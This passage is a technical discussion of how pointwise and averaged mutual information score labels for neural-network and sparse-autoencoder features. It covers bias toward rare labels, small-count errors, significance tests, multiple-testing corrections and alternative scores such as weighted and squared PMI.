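Two word pairs from Role and Nadif's study of the French Wikipedia show how large this effect can be. One is "champignon" (mushroom) and "basidiomycota", a major division of the fungi. The other is "chanson" (song) and "single". In the table, the first word of each pair stands in for the feature and the second for the label.

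| Pair | Firing rate | Precision | Recall | Ceiling (bits) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "champignon", "basidiomycota" | 0.007% | .94 | .51 | 13.76 | 13.66 |
| "chanson", "single" | 0.057% | .89 | .58 | 10.78 | 10.61 |

The two labels are about equally good, since "Basidiomycota" has slightly better precision and "single" has slightly better recall. Yet their PMIs differ by 3.05 bits, and 2.98 of those bits come from the difference in ceilings.

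A single threshold for a "good" label is therefore much stricter for common features than for rare ones. Church and Hanks gave a very rough rule that word pairs scoring above 3 bits tended to be interesting. The next table shows how precise a label must be to reach 3 bits at different firing rates. The last column gives the feature's entropy, which is the ceiling for averaged mutual information.

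| Firing rate | Highest possible PMI (bits) | Precision needed for 3 bits | Highest possible averaged mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | .80 | 0.469 |
| 1% | 6.64 | .08 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | .008 | 0.0114 |
| 0.01% | 13.29 | .0008 | 0.0015 |

The label "formal writing" passes this test for the shipping feature, at 3.25 bits, although the feature is inactive on more than 99% of formal writing. A label for a feature that fires on a tenth of all inputs would need to be right four times out of five to pass. With a threshold of 4 bits, no label for that feature could pass.

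Oikarinen and colleagues note that the units of real networks fire at widely different rates. Ranking features by the PMI of their best labels will therefore tend to put the rarest at the top, and readers may conclude that these are the best understood. Comparisons between SAEs have the same problem. If every feature in one SAE fires half as often as its counterpart in another, and the labels are equally precise, the first SAE's PMIs will all be one bit higher. CLIP-Dissect largely avoids this distortion because its ceiling is the same for every neuron in a layer.

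The choice of probe set also affects PMI. Suppose a researcher doubles the size of a probe set by adding text on which the feature is never active and the label never applies. Precision and recall stay the same, but the firing rate halves, so PMI goes up by one bit even though the feature and its label haven't changed.

Averaged mutual information moves in the opposite direction from PMI. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012) considers two words that each occur twice in a text and always occur together. When the text grows from ten words to a thousand, the pair's PMI rises from 2.17 to 8.96 bits. Its averaged mutual information falls from about 0.76 bits to 0.021 bits, because nearly all of the longer text contains neither word.

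Averaged mutual information makes common features look better explained than rare ones. A perfect label for a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs gets 0.0114 bits. For a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, a label with a precision and recall of only 0.3 gets 0.026 bits, more than twice as much. Neither pointwise nor averaged mutual information is safe for comparing features unless their firing rates are similar.

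### The case for specific labels

Some features are specific, and a score that favours precision can help to describe them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a neuron that fires on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. The label "grass" has excellent recall and would seem right to anyone who looked only at the most activating images, but PMI correctly favours "grass near animals", which has higher precision.

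Scores that neglect precision can reward labels that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method that relied too much on recall gave a high score to an explanation that covered every instance of "stop". The problem became more severe as autoencoders grew and their features became sparser and more specific.

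Generic labels also fail to tell features apart. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 82.1% of the 722 annotated features share their annotation with at least one other feature. Knowing a feature's annotation still leaves, on average, about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven. Notes on some of the "plural nouns" features mention algebra or scientific contexts, so more specific labels were possible.

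Research outside feature labelling also provides good evidence that a score with no penalty for common phrases tends to return them. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) studied a program that answered each message with the most probable reply. When asked its name, the program gave "I don't know" a higher probability than "My name is Robert". "I don't know" fits almost any question, and it appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data, which is a lot for one phrase.

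Li and colleagues then chose replies partly by the probability of the message given the reply, which is the counterpart of precision. On Twitter conversations, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of different word pairs divided by the number of words generated rose from .107 to .270.

Image captioning has the same weakness. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) took the five most frequent captions in a training set, such as one about a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court, and tested them on images where each caption mentioned an object that wasn't there. On 73% of the images, the captioning model gave at least one of these wrong captions a higher probability than at least one of the correct captions written by people. This criterion makes failures fairly easy to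 find, but 73% is still a striking figure.

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to rerank captions by mutual information, and MILAN's weighted score follows their work. Reranking improved results modestly, by up to 1.6 percentage points on a measure they had designed to reward unusual content and by up to a relative 2.4% on the average of several measures.

These results are a good argument for some penalty on common labels, but a weaker one for plain PMI, because a reply only has to fit one message and a caption only has to fit one image. If a picture shows a boy with his arm in a cast, a caption that mentions the cast is better for being specific, even though it fits hardly any other picture. A feature label, however, has to describe everything that activates the feature, so a label that is too narrow leaves out most of the feature's behaviour.

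An incomplete label may be good enough for some purposes. Role and Nadif say that whether specialised or general terms are better depends on the context. Someone searching a million features for anything connected with salvage law might be glad to find the shipping feature under "maritime salvage law", but that label would badly mislead someone who wants to know when the feature will be active.

PMI does not distinguish between two ways of narrowing a label. Changing "grass" to "grass near animals" excludes images that don't activate the neuron, which makes the label more accurate. Changing it again to "grass near sheep" excludes images that do activate it. PMI rises after the first change. After the second, it stays the same, or rises again if the neuron responds slightly more reliably to sheep. The second change is a mistake, but it can be detected only by measuring recall.

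## Errors from small counts and from searching many labels

Estimating probabilities from small counts causes errors that are separate from PMI's preference for rare labels. "Demurrage" has perfect precision on only one passage, which is much weaker evidence than 18 hits out of 20 for "maritime salvage law". PMI doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the ratios between counts, not on their size. Searching a long list of labels makes the problem worse, because some rare labels will coincide with the feature by luck, and PMI ranks them at the top.

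### How uncertain the score is

All the labels for a feature share its firing rate, so a confidence interval for precision converts into one for PMI. The table gives exact 95% intervals. They exclude a precision only if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. The last two rows are extra cases for comparison.

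| Label | Passages with the feature active | 95% interval for precision | PMI (bits) | 95% interval for PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal documents" | 800 of 2,000 | .38 to .42 | 8.64 | 8.56 to 8.72 |
| "maritime salvage law" | 18 of 20 | .68 to .99 | 9.81 | 9.42 to 9.95 |
| "demurrage" | 1 of 1 | .025 to 1 | 9.97 | 4.64 to 9.97 |
| (comparison) | 2 of 2 | .16 to 1 | 9.97 | 7.30 to 9.97 |
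| (comparison) | 5 of 5 | .48 to 1 | 9.97 | 8.90 to 9.97 |

The intervals for "legal documents" and "maritime salvage law" don't overlap, so the narrower label's lead is real. It comes from PMI's bias toward rare labels and would remain with more data. The lead of "demurrage" may not be real, since its true PMI could be four bits below that of "legal documents". A label with perfect precision must have five hits before its lower limit rises above the .40 of "legal documents", so Church and Hanks's arbitrary cutoff of more than five occurrences is about right here.

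These intervals treat the firing rate as known, but it is also an estimate. With 1,000 active passages, this adds an error of up to about 0.09 bits. The error is the same for every label, so it can't change their ranking.

Small counts also tend to push PMI upwards, as Dunning (1993) warned in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* about mutual information estimated directly from counts. One reason is that a count can't fall between zero and one. Suppose a label applies to 20 passages and has nothing to do with the shipping feature, so the expected count is 0.02. About 98% of the time the observed count is zero, and the label drops out of the ranking. The rest of the time the count is almost always one, which gives a PMI of 5.64 bits although the true value is zero, so the label appears in the ranking only when its PMI is overestimated.

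### Three significance tests

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a co-occurrence count at least as high as the observed one if feature and label were independent. Fisher's exact test calculates it directly. The test holds the totals N, F and L fixed and adds up the probabilities of the observed count and all higher ones:

p = sum over k from O to the smaller of F and L of [ C(F, k) × C(N − F, L − k) / C(N, L) ]

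Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For "demurrage" there is only one term. A passage picked at random has a 1,000 in 1,000,000 chance of activating the feature, so p = .001. *Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) describes continuing controversy about some exact methods, but little of it applies to a single passage.

Pearson's chi-square test and the log-likelihood ratio are approximations. Both compare observed and expected counts in all four cells of the table:

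X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

G² = 2 Σ O ln (O / E)

If the feature and label are independent and the counts are large enough, both statistics roughly follow the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For "demurrage", which has an expected count of 0.001, the two statistics differ greatly.

| Test | Statistic | p-value for "demurrage" |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | none needed | .001 |
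| Pearson's chi-square (X²) | 999 | below 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Log-likelihood ratio (G²) | 13.8 | about .0002 |

Nearly all of the X² comes from one cell, where a squared difference of about 1 is divided by 0.001. Dunning found the same problem in 31,777 words of text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. Eighteen pairs of adjacent words tied for the highest X², and 17 of them occurred only once, including "instance 280" and a misspelling, "sees posibilities". Of the 2,693 pairs in the analysis, 2,682 were too rare for the test to be valid, and the other 11 all contained the word "the".

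Dunning proposed G² instead and checked it in a simulation comparing samples of 100 and 10,000 for an event with a probability of 0.01. The results followed the chi-square distribution closely across six orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for G² at the simulated counts, but the expected count in the smaller sample was 1, a thousand times the expected count for "demurrage".

Moore (2004), in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, tested G² on much rarer events, using 500,000 matched English and French sentences from Canadian parliamentary debates. About 19.5 million pairs of an English and a French word coincided more often than expected by chance, and 93.2% of those pairs had expected counts below 5. When two words each occur once and coincide, the exact p-value is .000002, but G² is 28.24, which gives a chi-square p-value about 19 times too small.

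Moore then fitted a formula for converting G² into p-values on the same data, which should have favoured G². The formula still underestimated the number of pairs that would reach a given score by chance, at worst by a factor of about eight. These errors are far smaller than those of X². But Fisher's test took 67 minutes on the whole corpus and the approximation took 57, so Moore saw no reason to use the approximation.

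### Chance winners

A p-value of .001 applies to a label picked before looking at the data, but labelling programs search a long list and keep the best. Suppose there are 20,000 candidate labels, and 5,000 of them apply to one passage each. If none of the 5,000 is related to the feature, five should still coincide with it by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 99.3%. Each label that coincides gets 9.97 bits, the highest PMI possible for the feature. Nearly every feature with this firing rate would therefore have a spurious label with the top score, even if the list also contained an excellent one.

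For labels that come from the text, 5,000 may even be too low. In Moore's English sentences, 32.8% of the 52,921 different words occurred only once. A fixed list of common words would contain far fewer labels that occur only once.

Evert gives an example of such ties from the British National Corpus. The ten words with the highest PMI for "bucket" all score 13.31 bits. Six of them occur only once in the corpus, including "dippermouth", "axe-blade" and "bastarding". A PMI of 13.31 bits is the maximum for a firing rate of about 1 in 10,000, so about one in every 10,000 words that occur once should occur near "bucket" by chance. When Evert required at least five co-occurrences, the top words included "slop", "spade" and "mop".

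Moore shows how to estimate how many coincidences between rare items are real. The parliamentary sentences contained 17,379 English words and 22,512 French words that occurred only once, which makes about 391 million possible pairs. At a probability of .000002 each, 782.5 pairs should coincide by chance. The actual number was 19,312, so only about 4% were likely to be accidents. That share is reassuringly low, but it is still about 20,000 times the p-value of any single pair.

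The same comparison would work for feature labels. If chance predicts five single-passage labels for a feature and the program finds six, most of the six are probably due to chance. If it finds 100, about 95 are probably real. The result for translations may be unusually favourable, because a rare English word usually has its French equivalent in the matching sentence.

### Minimum counts and passages from the same document

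The simplest defence is to require at least two co-occurrences. If a label applies to two passages, the feature has about a one-in-a-million chance of being active on both. With 2,500 such labels, one feature in 400 should have a spurious winner, compared with 993 in 1,000 when a single co-occurrence was enough. An SAE with 131,000 features would still have about 330 spurious winners if every feature fired at this rate.

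This calculation assumes that passages are independent. Moore describes independence as the only assumption of Fisher's test, and Dunning acknowledges that it doesn't strictly hold for text, where word frequencies change with the topic. When a rare word occurs twice, both occurrences are often in the same document, and a feature that fires on one passage of a document is likely to fire on others nearby.

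Suppose the million passages come from 100,000 documents of ten passages each, and the feature's 1,000 active passages are all in 200 of these documents, five in each. An unrelated word that occurs in two passages of one document has a 1 in 500 chance of being in one of the 200. If it is, there is a 2 in 9 chance that both passages are active, so the overall chance is 1 in 2,250, more than 400 times the chance under independence. With 2,500 such words, about two thirds of features would again have a spurious winner.

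Requiring co-occurrences in two different documents fixes most of this problem. The chance of a word occurring once in each of two unrelated documents is back to about one in a million.

### Correcting for the number of labels

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for searches like this, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20,000 labels, a threshold of .05 becomes .0000025. "Demurrage" doesn't meet the new threshold, but a label with two hits out of two does if the passages are independent. Testing the labels against all 131,000 features takes 2.6 billion tests, and a label with perfect precision then needs four hits.

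Passing such a test shows only that an association is unlikely to be due to chance. The label "formal writing" passes easily because it coincides with the feature 950 times, compared with the 100 expected by chance, but it is still a poor label.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same correction to margins of error. They derive a margin that holds for every label on the list at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For precision, which they call recall, the margin is

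√( ln(2 × number of labels / 0.05) / (2L) )

where L is the number of inputs to which the label applies. With 20,000 labels, the margin is .06 for "legal documents" and .58 for "maritime salvage law". For "demurrage" it is 2.6, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. In simulations with a label that applied to 0.1% of inputs, Yan and colleagues found that precision was among the hardest of five measures to estimate. Recall and intersection over union were easier because their denominators include all the active inputs, which made up 5% of the total.

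A margin of .58 would leave the lead of "maritime salvage law" in doubt, but the formula is very conservative. An exact calculation gives the lead more support. If all 20,000 labels applied to 20 passages each and had a true precision of .40, there would be only about a 10% chance that any label would get 18 or more hits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research often skips such corrections. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this error with a language model with random weights. It correlates many components of the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each review is positive, and some of the correlations are significant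 at the .05 level. A correction would remove these results, but it would not prevent every such illusion, because other researchers have found SAE features that look interpretable in random networks.

A search can also start from one label and test many features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to positive or negative sentiment among the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features. The method makes a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no link of their own to sentiment. A classifier is trained on the originals and copies together, and a feature counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its copy's by enough. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 features passed.

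Failing a test doesn't show that a feature carries no relevant signal, though Enkhbayar concludes this about the other 75%. The 10% target is also uncertain, because it depends on how realistic the copies are. The copies come from a Gaussian distribution, while SAE features are often exactly zero. For example, one of the strongest discoveries was active on only 5% of the sentences.

### Permutation tests

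A permutation test replaces these formulas with shuffling. A program randomly reassigns the feature's activity across inputs, scores every label again and records the highest score. After many shuffles, it compares the highest score from the unshuffled data with the recorded ones. Because the program searches the same list of labels after each shuffle, the comparison accounts for the length of the list.

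With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough to get below .05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Testing 20,000 labels one at a time with a Bonferroni correction would take about 400,000 shuffles.

Plain PMI does very badly in this test. In the earlier example, at least one single-passage label reaches 9.97 bits in 99.3% of shuffles. No label can score higher than that, so no label is significant, however good it is. With a minimum count of two, shuffled scores rarely get that high, and real associations can be distinguished from chance.

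*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses a permutation test with a normalised form of averaged mutual information. The paper studies TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, on hospital emergency records, with diagnosis codes as the labels. Each shuffle keeps a visit's diagnoses together, which preserves the relations among the labels. ConceptTracer also scores selectivity, the share of a neuron's total mutual information that belongs to one label, and corrects for testing both scores.

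Knauer and colleagues dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases before starting, so small counts were much less of a problem. Every neuron has a best label, but under 1% had a significant association on both scores.

Shuffling single passages has the same weakness as a minimum count because it breaks up the documents, which makes chance coincidences look rarer than they are. Shuffling whole documents would avoid this.

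### Checking labels on new inputs

Another remedy is to choose the label on one set of inputs and score it again on another. An accidental match has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating on a new passage, so most labels chosen because of one will score poorly the second time. The second set should come from different documents, because an accidental match may recur within the same document.

Rescoring also corrects the exaggerated scores of labels that do have some connection to the feature. Suppose that 100 labels each apply to four passages and have a true precision of .50. About six of them will have four hits out of four by luck and score 9.97 bits, although their true PMI is 8.97 bits. A search would choose one of these six. On new inputs, that label's precision would fall to about .50.

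Very rare labels may be impossible to check this way. If "demurrage" applies to one passage in a million, there is a 37% chance that another million passages won't contain it. A program must then either reject the label or leave it untested. "Maritime salvage law" should turn up about 20 more times, enough for a useful check.

The second score also needs plenty of data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much prediction scores change when researchers draw new example passages from the same text. It used about 250 features from each of two language models, with text samples of 10,000 32-token sequences. It measured reliability as the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and values near or slightly below zero mean that the differences in scores are almost all noise.

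| Score | New examples, Pythia-160M | New examples, Apertus-8B | Reworded label, Pythia-160M | Reworded label, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −.02 | −.05 | .86 | .93 |
| Detection | .18 | .07 | .82 | .93 |
| Fuzzing | .35 | .16 | .24 | .27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depended on a label's wording but depended heavily on which examples were drawn. For both, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less, so one small held-out sample can't reliably show which features have good labels. Average scores hid this instability; on Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged only from .655 to .688 across four collections of text. Researchers would probably use simulation and detection scores, which don't involve mutual information, to check a label chosen by PMI.

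### Resampling the probe set

Yan and colleagues measured how often a label changes when the probe set does. They used the bootstrap, which draws a new probe set of the same size from the original with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They drew 100 such sets for each neuron and ran the labelling method on each one.

They compared CLIP-Dissect, using SoftWPMI, with NetDissect, an older method that compares the image regions that activate a neuron with human-annotated regions. The table shows how often the most frequent label was chosen and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

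| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top label | NetDissect, top label | CLIP-Dissect, labels for 90% | NetDissect, labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

For CLIP-Dissect, a third to a half of the runs gave a different label from the usual one. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a switch between near-synonyms. Mutual information also can't be blamed for all of the instability, since NetDissect was less stable on ConvNeXt-Base. Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect may generally be more stable because it uses image regions.

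The small exemplar set is probably part of the reason. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original images, so each run replaces around 37 of SoftWPMI's 100 exemplars with images that activate the neuron less. MILAN would lose five or six of its 15 exemplars, so its labels could well be even less stable.

A label that is stable across bootstrap samples may still be an accident. If "demurrage" matches the feature by luck on one passage, the match will recur in every bootstrap sample that includes the passage, which is about 63% of them. Resampling therefore can't reveal the coincidence, but testing on new inputs usually can.

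Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap to produce a set of labels that contains the desired one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes the desired label is among the candidates and would score highest with unlimited data. With PMI, the highest-scoring label is often too narrow, so the guarantee could apply to the wrong label.

Similar checks are appearing for related tasks. For methods that pick out the neurons responsible for a behaviour, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends repeating the selection on at least five resampled datasets and reporting how much the selected sets overlap.

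### Upward bias in averaged mutual information

Averaged mutual information also has a small-sample error. The true value is zero when feature and label are independent, but an estimate from counts can't be negative, and random variation nearly always makes it positive. Moore shows that G² equals 2N times the averaged mutual information in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Under independence, G² averages about 1, so the estimate averages about 1/(2N) nats.

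For a table with r rows and c columns, the bias is about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N) nats

The psychologist George Miller and the statistician William Madow worked out this bias in the 1950s, and subtracting it from the estimate is called the Miller–Madow correction. For a million passages and a two-by-two table, the bias is 0.0000007 bits. The averaged mutual information of "legal documents" is 0.0067 bits, more than 9,000 times as much, so the correction makes no practical difference.

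The bias from small counts matters more when there are few inputs and many categories. With 1,000 inputs, a yes-or-no label unrelated to the feature scores 0.014 bits on average if the feature's activations are sorted into 20 levels, and 0.0007 bits if they are sorted into two, active and inactive. For a feature that fires on a tenth of inputs, a label with a precision and recall of 0.3 has a true value of 0.026 bits with two levels, so the bias from using 20 levels is more than half as large as a modest real association. The bias is the same for every yes-or-no label on the same feature, so it hardly affects their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between features that have different numbers of levels or different sample sizes.

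Searching many labels causes a larger error than this average bias. Among 20,000 unrelated labels that are common enough for the chi-square approximation to work, the highest G² should be about 16, while the average is 1. The best label's estimated mutual information would be about 16 times the bias that the Miller–Madow correction removes. This estimate is only 0.00001 bits with a million passages, but with 1,000 it is 0.012 bits, more than the 0.0114 bits a perfect label could get for a feature that fires once in a thousand inputs.

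## Corrections and rival scores, and what each one repairs

PMI's rarity preference and its small-count error need different repairs, but papers on word association often treat them as one fault. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of methods that represent words by their co-occurrence counts, describes PMI as biased towards infrequent events. Its example is a word and a context that always occur together, which illustrates the rarity preference, a bias that affects counts of any size. Yet one of its remedies, adding a constant to every count, helps only when counts are small.

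A larger probe set with the same proportions reduces small-count error but leaves the rarity preference unchanged. Corrections that fade as the counts grow, such as minimum counts, discounts and added constants, therefore repair only small-count error.

Weighted PMI, powers of PMI and normalised PMI can reduce PMI's preference for rare labels, but they don't account for sample size because they depend only on proportions. One match out of one gets the same score as a million out of a million if the proportions are equal. These scores still usually give low ranks to labels that occur only once, because such labels have very low recall. Positive and shifted PMI fix neither problem.

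The table applies the main scores to the four labels for the shipping feature. The formulas follow below.

| Label | PMI | Normalised PMI | Squared PMI | Discounted PMI | G² | t-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | 3.25 | .32 | −6.79 | 3.24 | 3,996 | 27.6 |
| "legal documents" | 8.64 | .84 | −1.64 | 8.62 | 9,316 | 28.2 |
| "maritime salvage law" | 9.81 | .62 | −5.95 | 8.85 | 236 | 4.2 |
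| "demurrage" | 9.97 | .50 | −9.97 | 2.49 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Discounted PMI gets rid of the one-off label but still ranks an over-specific one, "maritime salvage law", first. Normalised PMI, squared PMI, G² and the t-score all rank "legal documents" first, though the t-score does so only by a narrow margin.

### Repairs for small counts

The simplest repair is to ignore any label whose co-occurrence count is below a minimum. Church and Hanks's requirement of more than five co-occurrences removes "demurrage", but then "maritime salvage law", with 18, has the highest score. Evert's results for "bucket" show the same problem in real text. With a minimum of five, the word with the highest PMI is "single-record", which occurs only eight times in the British National Corpus, five of them near "bucket". "Water" occurs near "bucket" 184 times and isn't in the top ten.

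A minimum of 20 would also remove "maritime salvage law", but only at this size of probe set. With a probe set ten times larger, the label would have 180 co-occurrences and pass. A minimum that grows with the number of active inputs, such as 10% of them, avoids this problem. It is equivalent to a minimum recall, so it also limits the rarity preference. A fixed minimum also leaves the rarest features without a label, since a feature that fires five times can't have six co-occurrences with anything.

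Pantel and Lin (2002), in *Discovering Word Senses from Text*, reduced PMI gradually instead of using a cutoff. Their program grouped 13,403 nouns by meaning, based on the contexts in which each noun occurred, such as "wine" after "sip". Because PMI favours infrequent words and contexts, they multiplied it by a discount:

discounted PMI = PMI × O / (O + 1) × m / (m + 1)

Here m is the smaller of F and L, the totals for the feature and the label. For "demurrage" both fractions are one half, so it loses three quarters of its PMI. "Maritime salvage law" loses about 10%, and "legal documents" loses 0.2%.

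Under this discount, a label with perfect precision needs 14 co-occurrences to outscore "legal documents", whereas the 95% interval for precision required only five. But the discount has less effect as the counts grow. With a probe set a thousand times larger, it would have almost none, and "demurrage" would win again.

The third repair, adding a constant to every count, also has less effect as counts grow. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (Jungmaier, Kassner and Roth, 2020) tested it on word vectors, which represent each word by its PMI with the words around it. The test measured how well the similarity of two vectors agreed with human ratings of the two words. A well-chosen constant improved the average result by about 16% with two million words of text, and by about 10% with eight million. With two million words, a constant of about 0.3 was too large and lowered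 the result by about 27%.

The best constant tended to be larger for larger collections of text, which small-count error alone shouldn't require. The constant may therefore also have been offsetting some of the preference for rarity, but this is hard to judge because the vocabulary grew with the text too.

The effect of the constant depends on which table it is added to. Jungmaier and colleagues add it to every cell of a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context. The equivalent for labelling is a table of all features by all labels, where adding the constant spreads a rare label's co-occurrences more evenly over the features.

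Adding 1 to each cell of a two-by-two table is much less useful, because it pulls precision towards one half. The precision of "demurrage" would fall from one out of one to two out of three, and its PMI would drop only to 9.38 bits. A label that applied to a single passage, on which the feature was inactive, would rise from zero out of one to one out of three. Its PMI would be 8.38 bits, almost as high as that of "legal documents".

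### Positive and shifted PMI

Positive PMI replaces every negative value with zero. Shifted PMI subtracts a constant first:

positive PMI = max(PMI, 0)

shifted PMI = max(PMI − log k, 0)

The shift comes from word2vec, a program that learns word vectors by distinguishing real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, explain that word2vec's training objective is optimized when the vectors reproduce PMI minus log k, where k is the number of random pairs for each real one. They applied the same shift to vectors made directly from counts, with k set to 1, 5 or 15.

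Both changes make sense for word vectors. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no program can use in a calculation. Jungmaier and colleagues add that a negative association is usually uninformative, since even people find it hard to name words that tend not to occur together.

Neither change affects which label ranks first, as long as at least one label stays above zero. With k = 15, the shift subtracts 3.91 bits, which would set "formal writing" to zero and leave "demurrage" first, followed by "maritime salvage law" and "legal documents". For any one feature, the shift is equivalent to requiring a minimum precision, which narrow labels meet most easily.

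### Weighted PMI as a balance of precision and recall

Weighted PMI reduces the reward for rarity by subtracting only part of the logarithm of label frequency. When all the probabilities come from the same counts, p(label given feature) is recall, so

weighted PMI = log recall − λ log label frequency

Label frequency equals recall × firing rate / precision. Substituting this gives

weighted PMI = (1 − λ) log recall + λ log precision − λ log firing rate

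The last term is the same for all of a feature's labels, so it doesn't affect their ranking. λ is the weight on precision, and 1 − λ is the weight on recall. Plain PMI sets λ to 1, which gives recall no weight.

For the shipping feature, "formal writing" scores highest when λ is below about .04, "legal documents" from there to about .82, "maritime salvage law" from .82 to .96, and "demurrage" above .96. The good label therefore scores highest over a very wide range, but the example makes the method look better than it should because the other three labels are so much worse.

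"Contracts", the narrower label from the earlier example, is a more serious rival, with a precision of .90 and a recall of .54, compared with .40 and .80 for "legal documents". The table shows which label wins with and without "contracts", and how much precision must rise to make up for halved recall.

| λ | Rise in precision that makes up for halving recall | Winner of the original four | Winner with "contracts" added |
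|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 times | "legal documents" | "legal documents" |
| 1/3 | 4 times | "legal documents" | "contracts", barely |
| 0.5 | 2 times | "legal documents" | "contracts" |
| 0.6 | 1.59 times | "legal documents" | "contracts" |
| 0.75 | 1.26 times | "legal documents" | "contracts" |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times | "maritime salvage law" | "contracts" |
| 1 | none needed | "demurrage" | "demurrage" |

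There is no statistical reason to prefer either of these labels, so choosing λ means deciding which kind of error matters more. "Contracts" is right nine times out of ten but misses nearly half of what activates the feature, while "legal documents" covers most of it but is wrong more often than not.

### Context smoothing and powers of PMI

Two corrections from linguistics turn out to be weighted PMI in another form. Levy and colleagues use context-distribution smoothing, which raises the count of each context word to a power α before turning the counts into probabilities. With labels in place of context words, the formula is

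smoothed PMI = log [ P(feature and label) / (P(feature) × Pα(label)) ]

Pα(label) = L^α / (sum of L^α over all labels)

An α below 1 gives rare labels a higher probability than their counts alone would, which lowers their PMI. For one feature, the firing rate and the sum over labels are constants, so smoothing ranks labels by log recall − α log L, exactly as weighted PMI does with λ = α.

Levy and colleagues took their α of 0.75 from word2vec, which improved their results on word-similarity and analogy tests by more than three points per task on average. They suspected that it worked partly by reducing PMI's preference for rare words, and the equivalence supports this. With α at 0.75, "legal documents" scores about half a bit higher than "maritime salvage law". This ranking doesn't depend on the size of the counts, so this kind of smoothing repairs the preference for rare words and not small-count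 error, despite its name.

Béatrice Daille introduced powers of PMI in a 1994 thesis on finding technical terms. They give more weight to the co-occurrence rate by raising it to a power k:

PMI with exponent k = log [ P(feature and label)^k / (P(feature) × P(label)) ]

The co-occurrence rate is recall × firing rate, so this equals

k log recall + (k − 1) log firing rate − log label frequency

Dividing the score by k doesn't change the order of the labels, and the firing rate is again a constant. That leaves log recall − (1/k) log label frequency, so an exponent of k ranks labels exactly as λ = 1/k does. Squared PMI corresponds to λ = 0.5 and cubed PMI to λ = 1/3. "Formal writing" would rank first only with an exponent of about 23 or more. An exponent below 1 corresponds to a λ above 1, which gives recall a negative weight and so rewards labels for covering fewer of the feature's activations.

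With an exponent of 2, the size of the probe set cancels out:

squared PMI = log [ O² / (F × L) ] = log (precision × recall)

For "legal documents" the product is .40 × .80, or .32, and its logarithm is −1.64. Hoang, Kim and Kan (2009), in *A Re-examination of Lexical Association Measures*, call two measures rank equivalent if they put the candidates in the same order. They found that squared PMI is rank equivalent to a much older measure, the Ochiai coefficient, which is the square root of precision × recall. They place intersection over union in a different group of rank-equivalent measures, with the harmonic mean of precision and recall (F1).

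Squared PMI also makes scores mostly comparable across features with different firing rates. A perfect label scores zero however often its feature fires, and adding irrelevant text to the probe set doesn't change the score. Neither holds for other exponents. With exponent k, a perfect label scores (k − 2) × log firing rate, so plain PMI (k = 1) gives higher scores to rare features and cubed PMI (k = 3) gives higher scores to common ones. Cubed PMI gives a perfect label −3.32 bits if its feature fires on 10% of inputs and −9.97 bits if it fires on 0.1%.

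In Role and Nadif's lists for "football", cubed PMI replaces "midfielder" with "league" at the top, followed by "clubs", "england", "players", "season" and "team". The two lists have no word in common in their top elevens. "League" clearly describes football better than "midfielder", but "england" and "national", which is also in the cubed top eleven, are too general to be of much use. Role and Nadif cite a warning in Croft and colleagues' textbook that giving more weight to co-occurrence can bring overly general words to the top.

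### Why λ means something else in CLIP-Dissect

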